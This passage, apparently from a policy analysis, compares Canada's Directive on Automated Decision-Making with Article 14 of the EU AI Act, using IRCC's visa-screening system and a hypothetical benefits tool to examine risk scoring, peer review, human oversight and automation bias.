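Published assessments follow the same arithmetic. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the workload in Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment scheme, give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. On the older scale, 30 out of 126 points is 24%, which matches the published result of Level I. The mitigation score, 29 out of 46, is 63%, which is below the threshold for a deduction, so the current score equals the raw score.

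Three more risk points would have raised the system's score to 26% and moved it to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the department would then have needed an outside expert's review, a public notice and an analysis of effects on different groups. The role of humans would not have changed, since the directive allows systems at both levels to make decisions without human involvement.

A Level II system at the federal immigration department came closer to qualifying for the deduction, with 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points (IRCC, 2023). Its mitigation score was 76% of the older maximum, two points too low to qualify. The deduction would have cut its risk score from 41% to 35%, which is still Level II. Neither of these systems received the deduction, and it would not have changed who makes the decision in either case.

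### Who checks the answers

A department that wants to avoid having a human make the final decision has an incentive to give its system a low risk score. Many of the risk questions call for judgment. For example, officials must decide whether a wrong refusal would have a "moderate" or a "high" impact on someone's finances, and both answers might be defensible for a benefit that makes up half of a household's income. Even a team acting in good faith is likely to lean towards the lower rating after spending two years on a tool.

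The main outside check is peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says suitable reviewers include people who have analysed data for bias, studied the social effects of government programmes or built automated systems. Reviewers must have a security clearance or be able to get one. Under the 2023 text, they could be academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations, government experts or paid contractors. A department could also publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert.

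Reviewers do examine the score. The December 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has them check whether the department answered every question accurately and whether its documents support the answers. They also consider whether any discrepancies suggest a different impact level and whether that would change the peer review requirement. A careful reviewer of the benefits tool could ask for the basis of each mitigation point and might find that the department had only 58.

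Under the 2023 text, a Level I system did not need peer review by an independent expert, so a department that wrongly scored its system at Level I would also have avoided the review most likely to expose the mistake. The Employment Insurance assessment lists the peer review requirement as "None", though nothing suggests that its score was wrong.

Other checks are weaker or come later. Departments must now formally approve each assessment. The 2024 draft gave this task to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, who may well be the person who wanted the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees compliance and tells departments to be ready to supply evidence for their answers on request. Departments must also publish the final results, so journalists, lawyers and advocacy groups can read the answers and object, but they usually cannot see the case files needed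 to check them.

### How the wording on oversight has changed

For several years the directive was much more specific about who decides than about what that person has to do. Under the heading "ensuring human intervention", both the version published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) and the 2023 text required departments to make sure that a system allowed for human intervention "when appropriate", as set out in Appendix C. The Government of Canada's announcement of the 2023 amendments listed seven changes, none of which concerned human intervention.

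Under the 2023 wording, the Ottawa caseworker had to make the final decision, but the human-involvement row did not require her to check the tool's recommendation first. A separate training duty came closer to requiring that check, because departments had to train employees well enough to "review, explain and oversee" the system's operations. At Level II, however, departments could meet this duty with documentation alone.

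The fourth review of the directive tried to fill in what oversight involves. In its November 2024 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat replaced "intervention" with "involvement" and proposed four changes of substance:

- **Review.** At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness".
- **Override.** People would be able to override the system's decisions at every level. At Levels III and IV, this would extend to its assessments, such as a risk score that an officer reads before deciding.
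- **Records.** Departments would document overrides, along with complaints and unexpected impacts, and use the findings to correct problems.
- **Training.** Everyone who develops, uses or manages a system, or makes decisions relating to it, would receive training suited to their role. At Levels III and IV it would cover technical aspects and be recurring.

The duty to review is probably the most important of these for the individual claimant. A caseworker who signs forty recommendations without opening a file has formally made forty final decisions but has not reviewed any of them for accuracy. The draft did not specify how long a review should take or what evidence it must be based on.

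The proposals would have changed the two lower levels most. The 2023 text let systems at those levels run without direct human involvement, and that row gave people no other role. Under the draft, the systems could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and have the power to override decisions. If the benefits tool fell to Level II, staff would not have to read each claim, but they would need to be able to reverse a bad refusal. Article 14 seems to permit a similar arrangement, in which staff monitor a system that acts by itself.

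Override records could help with this monitoring. If caseworkers reversed the tool's refusals of self-employed claimants ten times as often as its other refusals, the department would at least know to examine how the tool handles those claimants. The draft would have required the department to act on any problem it found.

The Secretariat also proposed tighter controls before launch. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme would approve Level I and II systems, which needed no approval to operate under the 2023 text. Peer reviewers would examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system, and departments could no longer publish in a journal instead. Before a system went into production, the department would send the Secretariat a summary of how its use was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements.

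The consultation on these proposals ran until 8 January 2025, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish the result in late spring. Parts of the draft evidently survived, including the duty to approve assessments. The Secretariat also refers on its current assessment page to a second reporting requirement, subsection 6.5.2, which was in the draft but not in the 2023 text. IAB Canada listed monitoring for human rights implications, another of the draft's additions, among the main elements of the updated directive.

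But the final version differs from the draft. The directive covers Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for assessing how a measure affects different groups, in subsection 6.3.8 and legal advice in subsection 6.3.12. In the draft, these were 6.3.7 and 6.3.10, so the final part on quality assurance has at least two subsections that the draft did not have. This evidence does not establish that the sentences on review, overrides and training stayed the same, so the draft is evidence of what the Secretariat wanted but not an authority for what a department must do.

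The questionnaire encourages some of the same practices by awarding points for them. In its spring 2025 wording, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat included a question about logging overrides and another about training on automation bias among the mitigation measures. A department that does neither can still complete the assessment and may still reach the threshold with points from other answers. For the Ottawa department, an override log might contribute to the 62 points that remove the need for a caseworker's decision, and if the tool then decided alone, there would be few overrides to log.

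## How would the two rules treat the same visa-screening system?

Since 2018, Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has run a real system comparable to the invented Ottawa benefits tool. It sorts applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas from outside Canada and automatically approves part of some applications. Canada's directive covers it at Level II. If an EU state ran the same system, the AI Act would almost certainly class it as high-risk, and Article 14 would apply. Neither rule would require an officer to make the final decision, although in Canada an officer does.

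### What the software does and what officers keep

A visa applicant has to pass two tests. As Daly (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, explains, eligibility depends on matters such as whether the applicant is likely to leave Canada before the visa expires, and admissibility on matters such as a criminal record. The software deals only with eligibility. Daly, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, describes roughly these steps:

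1. The system sets aside any file with a key sign of complexity, such as an applicant travelling with a child.
2. It sorts the remaining files into low, medium and high complexity.
3. It approves the eligibility of the low-complexity group. Officers assess eligibility in the other two.
4. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

Officers wrote some of the sorting rules. IRCC's Beijing office created the set that the department first deployed in April 2018 for applications from China, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* on Meurrens on Immigration, a lawyer's blog that draws on government records. Other rules come from machine learning. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives the example of a tool that scans past applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar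 file. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, warned Parliament that any bias in those past decisions is also a problem for the software.

The model sorts each file into a category using a decision tree, in effect a chain of simple questions. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the method and suggested trying more complex models. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which compared the published assessment and the review with applicants' posts on Reddit, found that IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. IRCC now has three models, one each for China, India and all other countries, according to its ministerial briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

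The system's main benefit is speed. When announcing that it would extend the system to all overseas applications, IRCC (2022) reported that officers could assess routine files 87% faster with it. A routine file is, for example, an application from someone Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years.

The software can find an applicant eligible and cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC lists an officer's power to overturn these findings among its safeguards, but overturning one can only hurt the applicant. An eligible person whom the software fails to approve needs instead a fair reading by the officer who gets the file.

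That officer does not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis. An officer who has to assess eligibility can still infer that the software did not approve it. IRCC teaches officers that a missing approval is not a recommendation to refuse, according to a government answer on openparliament.ca (2024). Even so, the inference may influence their decisions. IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, puts the approval rate for these visas at 49% as of 30 September 2025. If the software approves eligibility in 30 of every 100 files and officers grant all 30 visas, they must grant only 19 of the other 70, or 27%, to reach that rate. Experienced officers would probably notice that files without an automatic approval usually end in refusal.

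During the pilot, IRCC gave officers a random sample of about 10% of the automatic approvals without telling them how the software had classified the files. This tested whether officers would have made the same decision and kept some easy cases in their workload. Daly could not establish whether the practice continued after the pilot.

### The directive applied: Level II

Canada's directive covers the system because the Government of Canada applies it to both full and partial automation, including cases where "an officer makes the final decision". The 2023 text, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, also covers systems that make "a related assessment about a client". A finding that someone is eligible for a visa is such an assessment, even though the visa depends on a later step.

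IRCC published the assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the extension. It rated the system at Level II, and IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, confirms that rating.

The argument for a moderate rating is that the software only approves applications and that refusals are not permanent. IRCC reasons in its assessment, which Daly quotes, that a refused client "can reapply at any time". According to Das and colleagues, IRCC rates the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

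This seems fair for a postponed holiday. But one Reddit user in the study had applied for visas for her parents and been refused before she discovered that she was pregnant and needed them there for the birth in November. A visa granted the following spring would have come too late. An officer, not the software, would have made that refusal. Posts like hers also cannot show how common such cases are, and only about 5% of the posts that Das and colleagues collected fell into groups specifically about these visas. Her post does show that whether a refusal is "reversible" depends on timing, which the assessment largely ignores.

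The directive requires peer review for Level II systems. The review that IRCC published with its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the public record for the system, dates from 2018. It predates both the directive and the third model, which covers most of the world's countries. The assessment acknowledges that the review does not address everything the directive requires.

The directive does not require a final human decision at Level II, so the visa officer's role comes from IRCC's design and whatever immigration law requires. IRCC also gave a Level II rating to a second system, used for emergency travel from Ukraine. That software approves eligibility, records admissibility and makes the final approval decision on some applications, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

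All seven assessments that IRCC had published by late 2023 were at Level II, including one for software that helps process refugee sponsorships, so the directive did not require a human to make the decisions in any of those systems. IRCC could perhaps also automate final approvals of ordinary visitor visas and stay at Level II.

A Level III rating would change little in the current process because an officer already decides every case. It would mainly prevent IRCC from later removing officers from these decisions.

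### The AI Act applied: high-risk

If Portugal's immigration authority built the same system for its own visas, it would be both provider and deployer. It is realistic to assume that the authority would build the system itself, since IRCC told Parliament that it had no contracts with outside suppliers for systems within the directive's scope.

Point 7 of Annex III covers AI systems that help public authorities examine visa applications "with regard to the eligibility" of the applicants, which describes the software almost exactly. A separate entry for systems that assess the risk of irregular migration may also apply, because eligibility depends partly on whether the applicant is likely to leave on time.

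The authority could still try to use the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It is available where the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
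- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The second and third conditions do not fit, because the software acts before the officer does. An automatic approval is more than preparation, because it settles one of the two tests unless an officer reopens it. The officer's final decision is not enough for an exemption either, because the Commission's draft guidelines disregard human involvement when classifying a system. Both points count against the authority's best argument, which would be that sorting files is preparation and that an officer makes every decision.

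Even if the authority won the argument about preparation, it could not use the exemption for a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements. A model that uses someone's travel history to estimate whether they qualify for a visa seems to meet this definition.

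The authority might reply that the model predicts what an officer would decide, not what the applicant would do. That argument would probably fail, because the officer's decision depends largely on whether the applicant will leave, and the model can predict that decision only by evaluating the applicant's data.

Article 14 would therefore apply once the high-risk requirements take effect, and compliance might require some changes to the Canadian design. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, but IRCC's officers do not see the rules or the analysis. Portugal could also withhold these from its visa officers and assign oversight to a separate team that knows the rules, compares results across countries and can switch off the automatic approvals. Article 14 appears to allow this, since it does not require the overseer and the decision-maker to be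 the same person. The drawback is that visa officers would not know why the software had passed a file to them, and the team that understood the software would rarely read individual files.

### When a minor role takes a tool outside the rules

Canada's directive covers a system even if it only helps an officer, and the system's role affects how many points it scores. Under the AI Act, a listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if its role is minor enough, and then Article 14 does not apply.

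For example, Portugal might drop the automatic approvals and the prediction, and keep only a machine-learning tool that recognises the language of an applicant's documents and sends the file to an officer who reads that language. This is a narrow procedural task with no profiling, so the tool would probably be exempt. Portugal would have to document its reasoning and register the tool, but it would not have to give anyone the five abilities in Article 14.

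In practice, it is less clear which systems Canada's directive covers than the scope guide suggests. The guide includes systems that support a decision "at any point", but the Government of Canada's list of tools states that no assessment is necessary for a tool that neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision. On that basis, IRCC has not assessed the software that assigns study permit applications to officers, or the equivalent software for visitor visa applications from people already in Canada. It has assessed the sorting of overseas visitor visa applications because the model that sorts them also approves eligibility. Yet it lists an assessment as "in progress" for a tool that only gathers application information into one spreadsheet.

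A Canadian department can therefore also keep a minor tool out of the assessment process. The EU exemption at least has written conditions, never covers profiling, and requires whoever claims it to document the claim. The 2023 text of the directive does not require a department to document that it considers a tool out of scope, although IRCC does list several such tools publicly.

The directive also covers software that does not use AI. Three of IRCC's seven published assessments, including the one for Ukraine, concern systems that the department says do not use AI. The Ukraine system can approve an application without an officer, but the AI Act would probably not cover it because it runs only on rules that officers developed. The visitor visa system would be high-risk under the Act, even though an officer makes every final decision.

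### The two rules side by side

The table compares the rules as they would apply to the visitor visa system, using the 2023 text of the directive for Canada.

| | Canada's directive, Level II | EU AI Act, high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Immigration authority, as provider and deployer |
| What triggers it | System makes or assists an administrative decision or related assessment | AI system has a use listed in Annex III and is not exempt under Article 6(3) |
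| Must a human make the final decision? | No | No |
| What the overseer must be able to do | No specific abilities at this level | Understand and monitor, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override, stop |
| Training | Documentation | Necessary competence and training, with no set course |
| Records | Documentation of the system's decisions | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
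| Public disclosure | Impact assessment and peer review findings | Registration in a non-public part of the EU database |

### What would change for an applicant

An applicant whose file goes to an officer would notice little difference between the two rules in who decides. Both would permit the present arrangement, and neither forbids a government from automating more of it. The AI Act might do more for people whom the software wrongly leaves out of the fast group. Its oversight duty would assign someone to monitor the model, and that person might notice that applicants from one country are almost never approved automatically. Canada's directive also requires bias testing and monitoring of outcomes, but Das and colleagues found that the visa assessment refers to testing for gender and contains little about nationality or wealth.

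The difference in public disclosure is larger. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, providers and public authorities register migration systems in a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and national authorities can read. Article 26(11) entitles applicants to know that a high-risk system is in use, but they could not look up how it sorts files. In Canada, anyone can download the assessment, which is why Daly, as well as Das and colleagues, could study the system.

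Applicants most want to know what an officer will accept, and they still cannot learn this from the Canadian documents. Many of the supporting materials, such as the results of bias tests, are not public, and only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. On Reddit, applicants compare bank balances and travel histories to guess. One post quoted a transit visa refusal that cited insufficient assets. The applicant had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours, and the poster asked whether this was "not enough".

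Both rules offer some right to an explanation, but it is unclear whether either would help in a case like this. The directive's 2023 text requires a "meaningful explanation" of how and why the decision was made, in a form that depends on the impact level. The department may consider a letter with a standard reason sufficient, even if it doesn't tell the applicant which figure was too low.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role when a decision based on its output significantly affects them. An officer who refused a visa could argue that the software made no recommendation, so the refusal was not based on its output. The Act's scope provision also refers to affected persons "located in the Union", and someone applying for a visa from Manila or Lagos is usually outside it.

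## What do the rules require about automation bias?

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. The 2023 text of Canada's directive does not use the term. It appears elsewhere in Canada in a scored question, in guidance and in one department's account of its own tools, but none of these obliges a department to act against the bias. Both rules depend on people who may be prone to automation bias, and a caseworker who approves whatever the system recommends provides no check on it.

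### The wording of Article 14(4)(b)

Article 14(4)(b) requires a provider to deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely automatically, or too much, on its output. "Remain" suggests that the awareness has to last, so one slide in an induction course would probably not be enough if the caseworker has forgotten it two years later. But people can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. The caseworker may also accept that people trust software too much but believe that she is an exception.

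The clause covers both over-reliance and automatic reliance. A caseworker over-relies on a recommendation if she gives it more weight than the evidence justifies. She relies on it automatically if she accepts it without thinking, and this seems to apply even when the recommendation is correct.

Suppose the Toronto firm is choosing between two designs for the benefits tool. One only adds a permanent reminder about automation bias. The other never mentions bias but hides the recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own view. Hiding the recommendation might do more to prevent over-reliance, but the reminder matches the wording of the clause more closely. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act limits the options unnecessarily by mentioning only awareness, since some measures reduce a bias without making anyone aware of it.

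### How the clause got into the Act

The Commission included the reference to automation bias in its original draft of the AI Act, dated 21 April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative history for the reason and found little. In the draft's introduction, the Commission noted that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had called in October 2020 for more effort against the risk of bias. Two of the draft's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, also mentioned bias but gave no examples of automation bias.

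In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases. It said experiments had shown that misplaced confidence can raise a system's autonomy "beyond the supporting role for which it was originally designed", while people miss opportunities to practise their own skills. It concluded that high-risk systems need safety by design and meaningful oversight based on appropriate training "in order to overcome such automation bias".

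Overcoming a bias is harder than remaining aware of it. The Act's final recital on oversight, recital 73, does not repeat Parliament's warning or mention the experiments. A court trying to determine how much lawmakers expected of providers would therefore have very little explanation beyond the clause itself.

### The only cognitive bias in the Act

Psychologists have described many cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, but the AI Act mentions only automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to mention any cognitive bias explicitly.

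Overseers are probably subject to biases other than automation bias. A caseworker who already suspects an applicant of hiding income, for example, may show confirmation bias by treating a recommended refusal as proof. The most important bias the rules omit is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. It is roughly the opposite of automation bias, so a measure against one could make the other worse.

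Warnings about automation bias can make decisions less accurate if they lead caseworkers to reject correct recommendations. Suppose the benefits tool recommends the right outcome in 950 of 1,000 cases. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation makes 50 wrong decisions. If constant warnings lead her to reverse 100 recommendations at random, she will on average correct five of the tool's errors and add 95 of her own, for a total of 140 wrong decisions. When the only options are to grant or refuse, overrides improve accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

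Laux and Ruschemeier think the clause could push providers to encourage too little trust in their systems. A provider worried about compliance might make its software express doubts about its own results, since the Act requires protection against too much trust and doesn't mention too little. The resulting mistakes would harm the agency and any applicants refused by a caseworker who distrusted the tool's correct recommendation to approve them, but not the provider. A provider could instead estimate how often people will accept bad outputs and reject good ones, and design the system to minimize the total harm from errors, but the clause doesn't require this.

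They also offer a charitable explanation for the one-sided wording. Lawmakers may have been willing to tolerate human mistakes as long as those mistakes did not hand decision-making power to machines. On this view, wrongly rejecting a recommendation is less serious than wrongly following one, because a person still made the decision. But this explanation fits poorly with the Act's stated purpose for oversight, which, as Corrêa and colleagues noticed, leaves out autonomy. An applicant who loses her benefit suffers the same harm whether someone wrongly overrode the recommendation or wrongly accepted it.

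### Who controls the causes of the bias

Article 14(4)(b) places its duty on the provider, but over-reliance happens at the deployer's premises, and the deployer controls many of its causes. The table shows how the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier collect from the psychological literature apply to the benefits tool.

| Cause | Example in the benefits office | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | "Refuse" in large red letters, payslips three menus down | Provider |
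| Instructions | A manual that does or doesn't explain automation bias | Provider |
| Training | No practice with faulty recommendations | Mainly the deployer |
| Workload and task complexity | Four minutes for a complicated file | Mainly the deployer |
| Accountability | Nobody reviews the recommendations that staff accept | Deployer |
| Social environment | A supervisor who dislikes exceptions | Deployer |
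| Tiredness and conscientiousness | The fortieth file of the day | Deployer in part, through shifts and selection |

Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to the Act's origins in product-safety law, which focuses on the product's maker. During the negotiations, lawmakers discussed shifting a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final Article 14 does not reflect this.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign overseers with the "necessary" competence and support but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that what is "necessary" depends on the overseer's role under Article 14. On their reading, if lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to write into the Act, a caseworker who has never heard of it lacks some of the necessary competence. Deployers would then also have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers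 control its causes. They could teach staff about the bias, test people's susceptibility before choosing them as overseers, form more varied teams or spread the work more evenly.

Laux and Ruschemeier consider this reading plausible. It is most convincing for training, which Article 26(2) explicitly requires. A limit on workload is harder to derive from it, because a lighter workload may make over-reliance less likely without making anyone more aware of the risk.

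### Would a warning notice be enough?

The Act does not tell providers how to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that firms will treat the duty as a matter of notification. For example, the Toronto firm could add a notice to the login page that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations. The caseworker would dismiss it every morning, and the firm would keep a screenshot as evidence of compliance.

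No earlier EU rule helps to settle whether this is enough, since, to their knowledge, EU law had never before required anyone to make people aware of their own cognitive biases. The nearest model they find is work on racial and gender bias in courts, especially in the United States. Researchers there have suggested these measures:

- building reminders of human fallibility into the screens that decision-makers use;
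- slowing the pace of decisions and simplifying the task, so that people have time to think;
- designing screens that do not provoke frustration or anger;
- recording decisions, so that a pattern can emerge over time.

A provider could adapt several of these measures. For example, the benefits tool could delay a refusal for a minute and prompt the caseworker to name the document that supports it. But psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, not prejudice, so a measure that helps judges notice a racial stereotype may not help a caseworker notice that an income record has the wrong date of birth.

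Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is not always enough. They start from paragraph 1, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and take effectiveness to be the legal standard for the whole article, including point (b). On their reading, measures to raise awareness must work and someone must check whether they do, or else the word "effectively" has no meaning. They add that, since awareness is meant to make the bias less common, an occurrence of the bias could count as evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

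The provider arguably only has to *enable* awareness of automation bias, so a good screen and clear instructions would be enough, whatever happens in the office that uses the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier think this reading gives too little weight to the word "effectively". They seem right that a notice nobody reads should not pass. Their further claim that the occurrence of bias shows a breach is less secure, because the same evidence might point to either the provider or the organisation using the tool. If caseworkers accept most of the tool's errors in only one office out of ten, that office's workload is a likely cause, but if this happens in all ten, the screen is a more likely one. A regulator would need to compare offices before deciding whom to fine.

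For the longer term, Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the "state of research" on automation bias, and preferably on human interaction with AI in general. Laws on technology often contain such clauses. Providers would have to keep up with new findings, and the duty could extend to algorithm aversion and other biases without an amendment to the Act. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most reliable way to comply, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require this expense for every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper.

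The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias. With a reference to research, a firm could still cite the studies that suit its design where the research is unsettled. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to look closely at who produced the evidence and give more weight to public or independent institutions. They also acknowledge that industry may capture the standard-setting process.

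### Tools that the clause does not reach

Under the EU AI Act, a system's tendency to produce automation bias is not a criterion for classifying it as high-risk. Article 14(4)(b) applies only to high-risk systems, so however persuasive its software is, a provider that successfully claims an exemption under Article 6(3) has no duty under that clause.

Laux and Ruschemeier are most concerned about the exemption for tools that detect patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Suppose a caseworker grants a benefit, and a tool then flags her decision as unlike past decisions. She sees the flag, assumes she has missed something and changes the grant to a refusal. The flag was only meant to prompt a second look, but in practice it changed the outcome. The Act does not define what a proper review involves.

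One proposal would require providers to check the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b) when they assess their own claim to an exemption. The provider of the flagging tool would then have to consider how caseworkers are likely to react to a flag before declaring that it does not influence them. This modest addition would make the Act more consistent, but its proponents leave open whether it would protect people adequately.

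### Why a breach is hard to prove

Breaching Article 14(4)(b) can lead to a substantial fine, so it matters what an authority could prove. Awareness is an internal state, but that alone does not make it impossible to prove, since criminal courts regularly infer intent from outward evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier identify two further problems.

A single decision rarely reveals a bias. Suppose the Lisbon caseworker signs a refusal based on another person's income. She may have followed the tool without looking, or she may have compared the records carefully and misread a surname, as she could have done without any software. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what she would have decided without the recommendation, which usually takes many decisions and some form of comparison. Psychologists get that comparison by running experiments, but Laux and Ruschemeier say that restaging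 a real office this way after something has gone wrong would probably cost too much and take too long.

A standardised test for automation bias might one day make this easier, but a court might give it little weight. Psychologists have long used a similar test, the Implicit Association Test, to measure unconscious social bias, and they still disagree about how well it predicts behaviour.

Laux and Ruschemeier regard expert testimony as the only workable way, for now, to prove automation bias. A psychologist would review the system's logs and people's working conditions, including the information they received about the bias. If the logs show that a caseworker confirmed 40 refusals in 20 minutes, and each file has a dozen pages, the expert can reasonably infer that she did not read the files. The EU's Court of Justice does little fact-finding and relies on what the parties submit. In earlier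 cases involving scientific uncertainty, it has considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

The other problem is that people may disagree about the right answer. Whether an override or an acceptance is an error depends on what the correct outcome was. With the mixed-up income records, that is clear once somebody checks the names, but in hiring it often isn't, as Laux and Ruschemeier show with an example from research by Langer, Baum and Schlicker.

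In the example, software selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider has adopted a fairness test that requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women (30%) and four men (40%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test.

The recruiter who oversees the software, or the recruiter's supervisor, may still judge the selection fair. That would be reasonable with so few candidates, because one more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal. If the software had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would not plausibly explain the difference, but the employer could still argue that it reflected relevant qualifications.

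The provider's threshold does not bind the recruiter either. Article 14 requires oversight to protect fundamental rights, and Laux and Ruschemeier hold that the relevant standard for this is EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. The provider, the employer and a court could therefore reach different conclusions about the same shortlist. If the recruiter accepts it, an investigator may see either automation bias or a sensible decision, depending on whether they think the shortlist was fair.

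The problem is even greater for AI that assists judges, which can also be high-risk, because there is no independent correct answer to check a judgment against. Only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can assess whether the judgment was right.

The wording of the clause may partly avoid these disputes. If "automatically relying" covers unthinking acceptance even of correct outputs, an authority would not have to prove that the shortlist was unfair. It could instead show that the recruiter accepted hundreds of shortlists without opening an application. Logs are better evidence of this than of what a fair shortlist would have looked like. However, they would not reveal a recruiter who opened every application but read it with the software's ranking in mind and agreed each time.

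### Where automation bias appears in Canadian documents

Neither the 2023 text of Canada's directive nor the November 2024 draft contains the term "automation bias". In both, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to test a system's data and model for unintended biases before launch, but not to test the people who use the system.

The draft would have addressed part of the problem without calling it automation bias. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that humans review outputs for accuracy at Levels III and IV, and that clients refused a benefit or service at Levels II to IV be told how officers used the system's output. A caseworker who had to explain this for each refusal would have a reason to look at the evidence before signing, and accountability is one of the factors that Laux and Ruschemeier list. However, a department could defeat the purpose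 by giving every client the same standard sentence.

Since the final directive differs from the draft, the version now in force may still contain the term.

In Canada's rules, the closest thing to a binding reference to automation bias is a scored question in the impact assessment about training on this bias. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes the assessment as mandatory, so departments have to answer the question, but the assessment does not require them to provide the training.

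The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, last modified on 12 August 2026, gives the fullest treatment of automation bias. It covers tools that produce text, images or code, and defines automation bias as the tendency to favour the results of automated systems "even in the presence of contrary information from non-automated sources". This definition is narrower than the AI Act's. It clearly applies to a caseworker who signs a refusal that the payslips contradict, but less obviously to one who accepts a correct recommendation without reading anything.

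The guide is also broader because it warns of confirmation bias. People may write prompts that reflect what they already believe and then receive answers that reinforce it. The Government of Canada advises public servants to form their own views before asking an AI tool for ideas, to word prompts neutrally and to review the output even if the tool seems reliable. Forming a view first resembles the design that hides the recommendation.

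All the advice under that heading is for individual users. For most of the other risks, such as inaccurate content, the guide also has advice for institutions that deploy a tool. It has none for overreliance, although elsewhere it makes institutions responsible for giving employees access to training. The guide is not binding, and federal institutions are only "encouraged" to use it as they develop their own guidance. If the Ottawa tool used a language model to summarise claimants' files, the directive would bind the department and the guide would advise its caseworkers, but if the tool was a conventional scoring model, the guide's advice on automation bias would not be addressed to them.

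The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers systems that carry out tasks by themselves, does not use the term "automation bias" but focuses more on the organisation. It warns that under workload pressure, employees may begin to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions, whether or not the outputs are trustworthy. It tells departments to monitor staff for overreliance, plan for fatigue among people who check the system, and occasionally have experts do the task by hand for comparison. It also mentions "underuse" as something to avoid, acknowledging that people can trust a system too little. This is also guidance, so ignoring its advice on monitoring would not by itself breach the directive.

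The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), which recommends how departments should organise their use of AI, does not mention automation bias. But it advises departments to read the directive and the generative AI guide before adopting AI, and an official who did so would find the definition there.

IRCC also addresses automation bias in its published assessment of tools that sort immigration applications using rules written by its staff. The department reports that it trains officers not to let the sorting influence their decisions. Its user manual also explains that the categories are administrative groupings and do not indicate an applicant's risk level. IRCC says these measures reduce the risk of automation bias. The assessment describes what IRCC chose to do and places no duty on other departments.

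Like the AI Act, IRCC's approach relies on people to resist automation bias once they have been told about it. The department also runs a continuing quality check on whether officers make the same positive findings on eligibility. Agreement is good evidence only if the officers do not know how the tool classified the file, because officers who know may agree with the tool out of automation bias.

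## Can people do the overseeing these rules assign to them?

People can do some of this overseeing, but not reliably. In experiments, they accept many wrong recommendations and reject many right ones, so a human check can make decisions less accurate than the system's own output. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The most important counterevidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many faulty scores.

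### When people follow wrong advice

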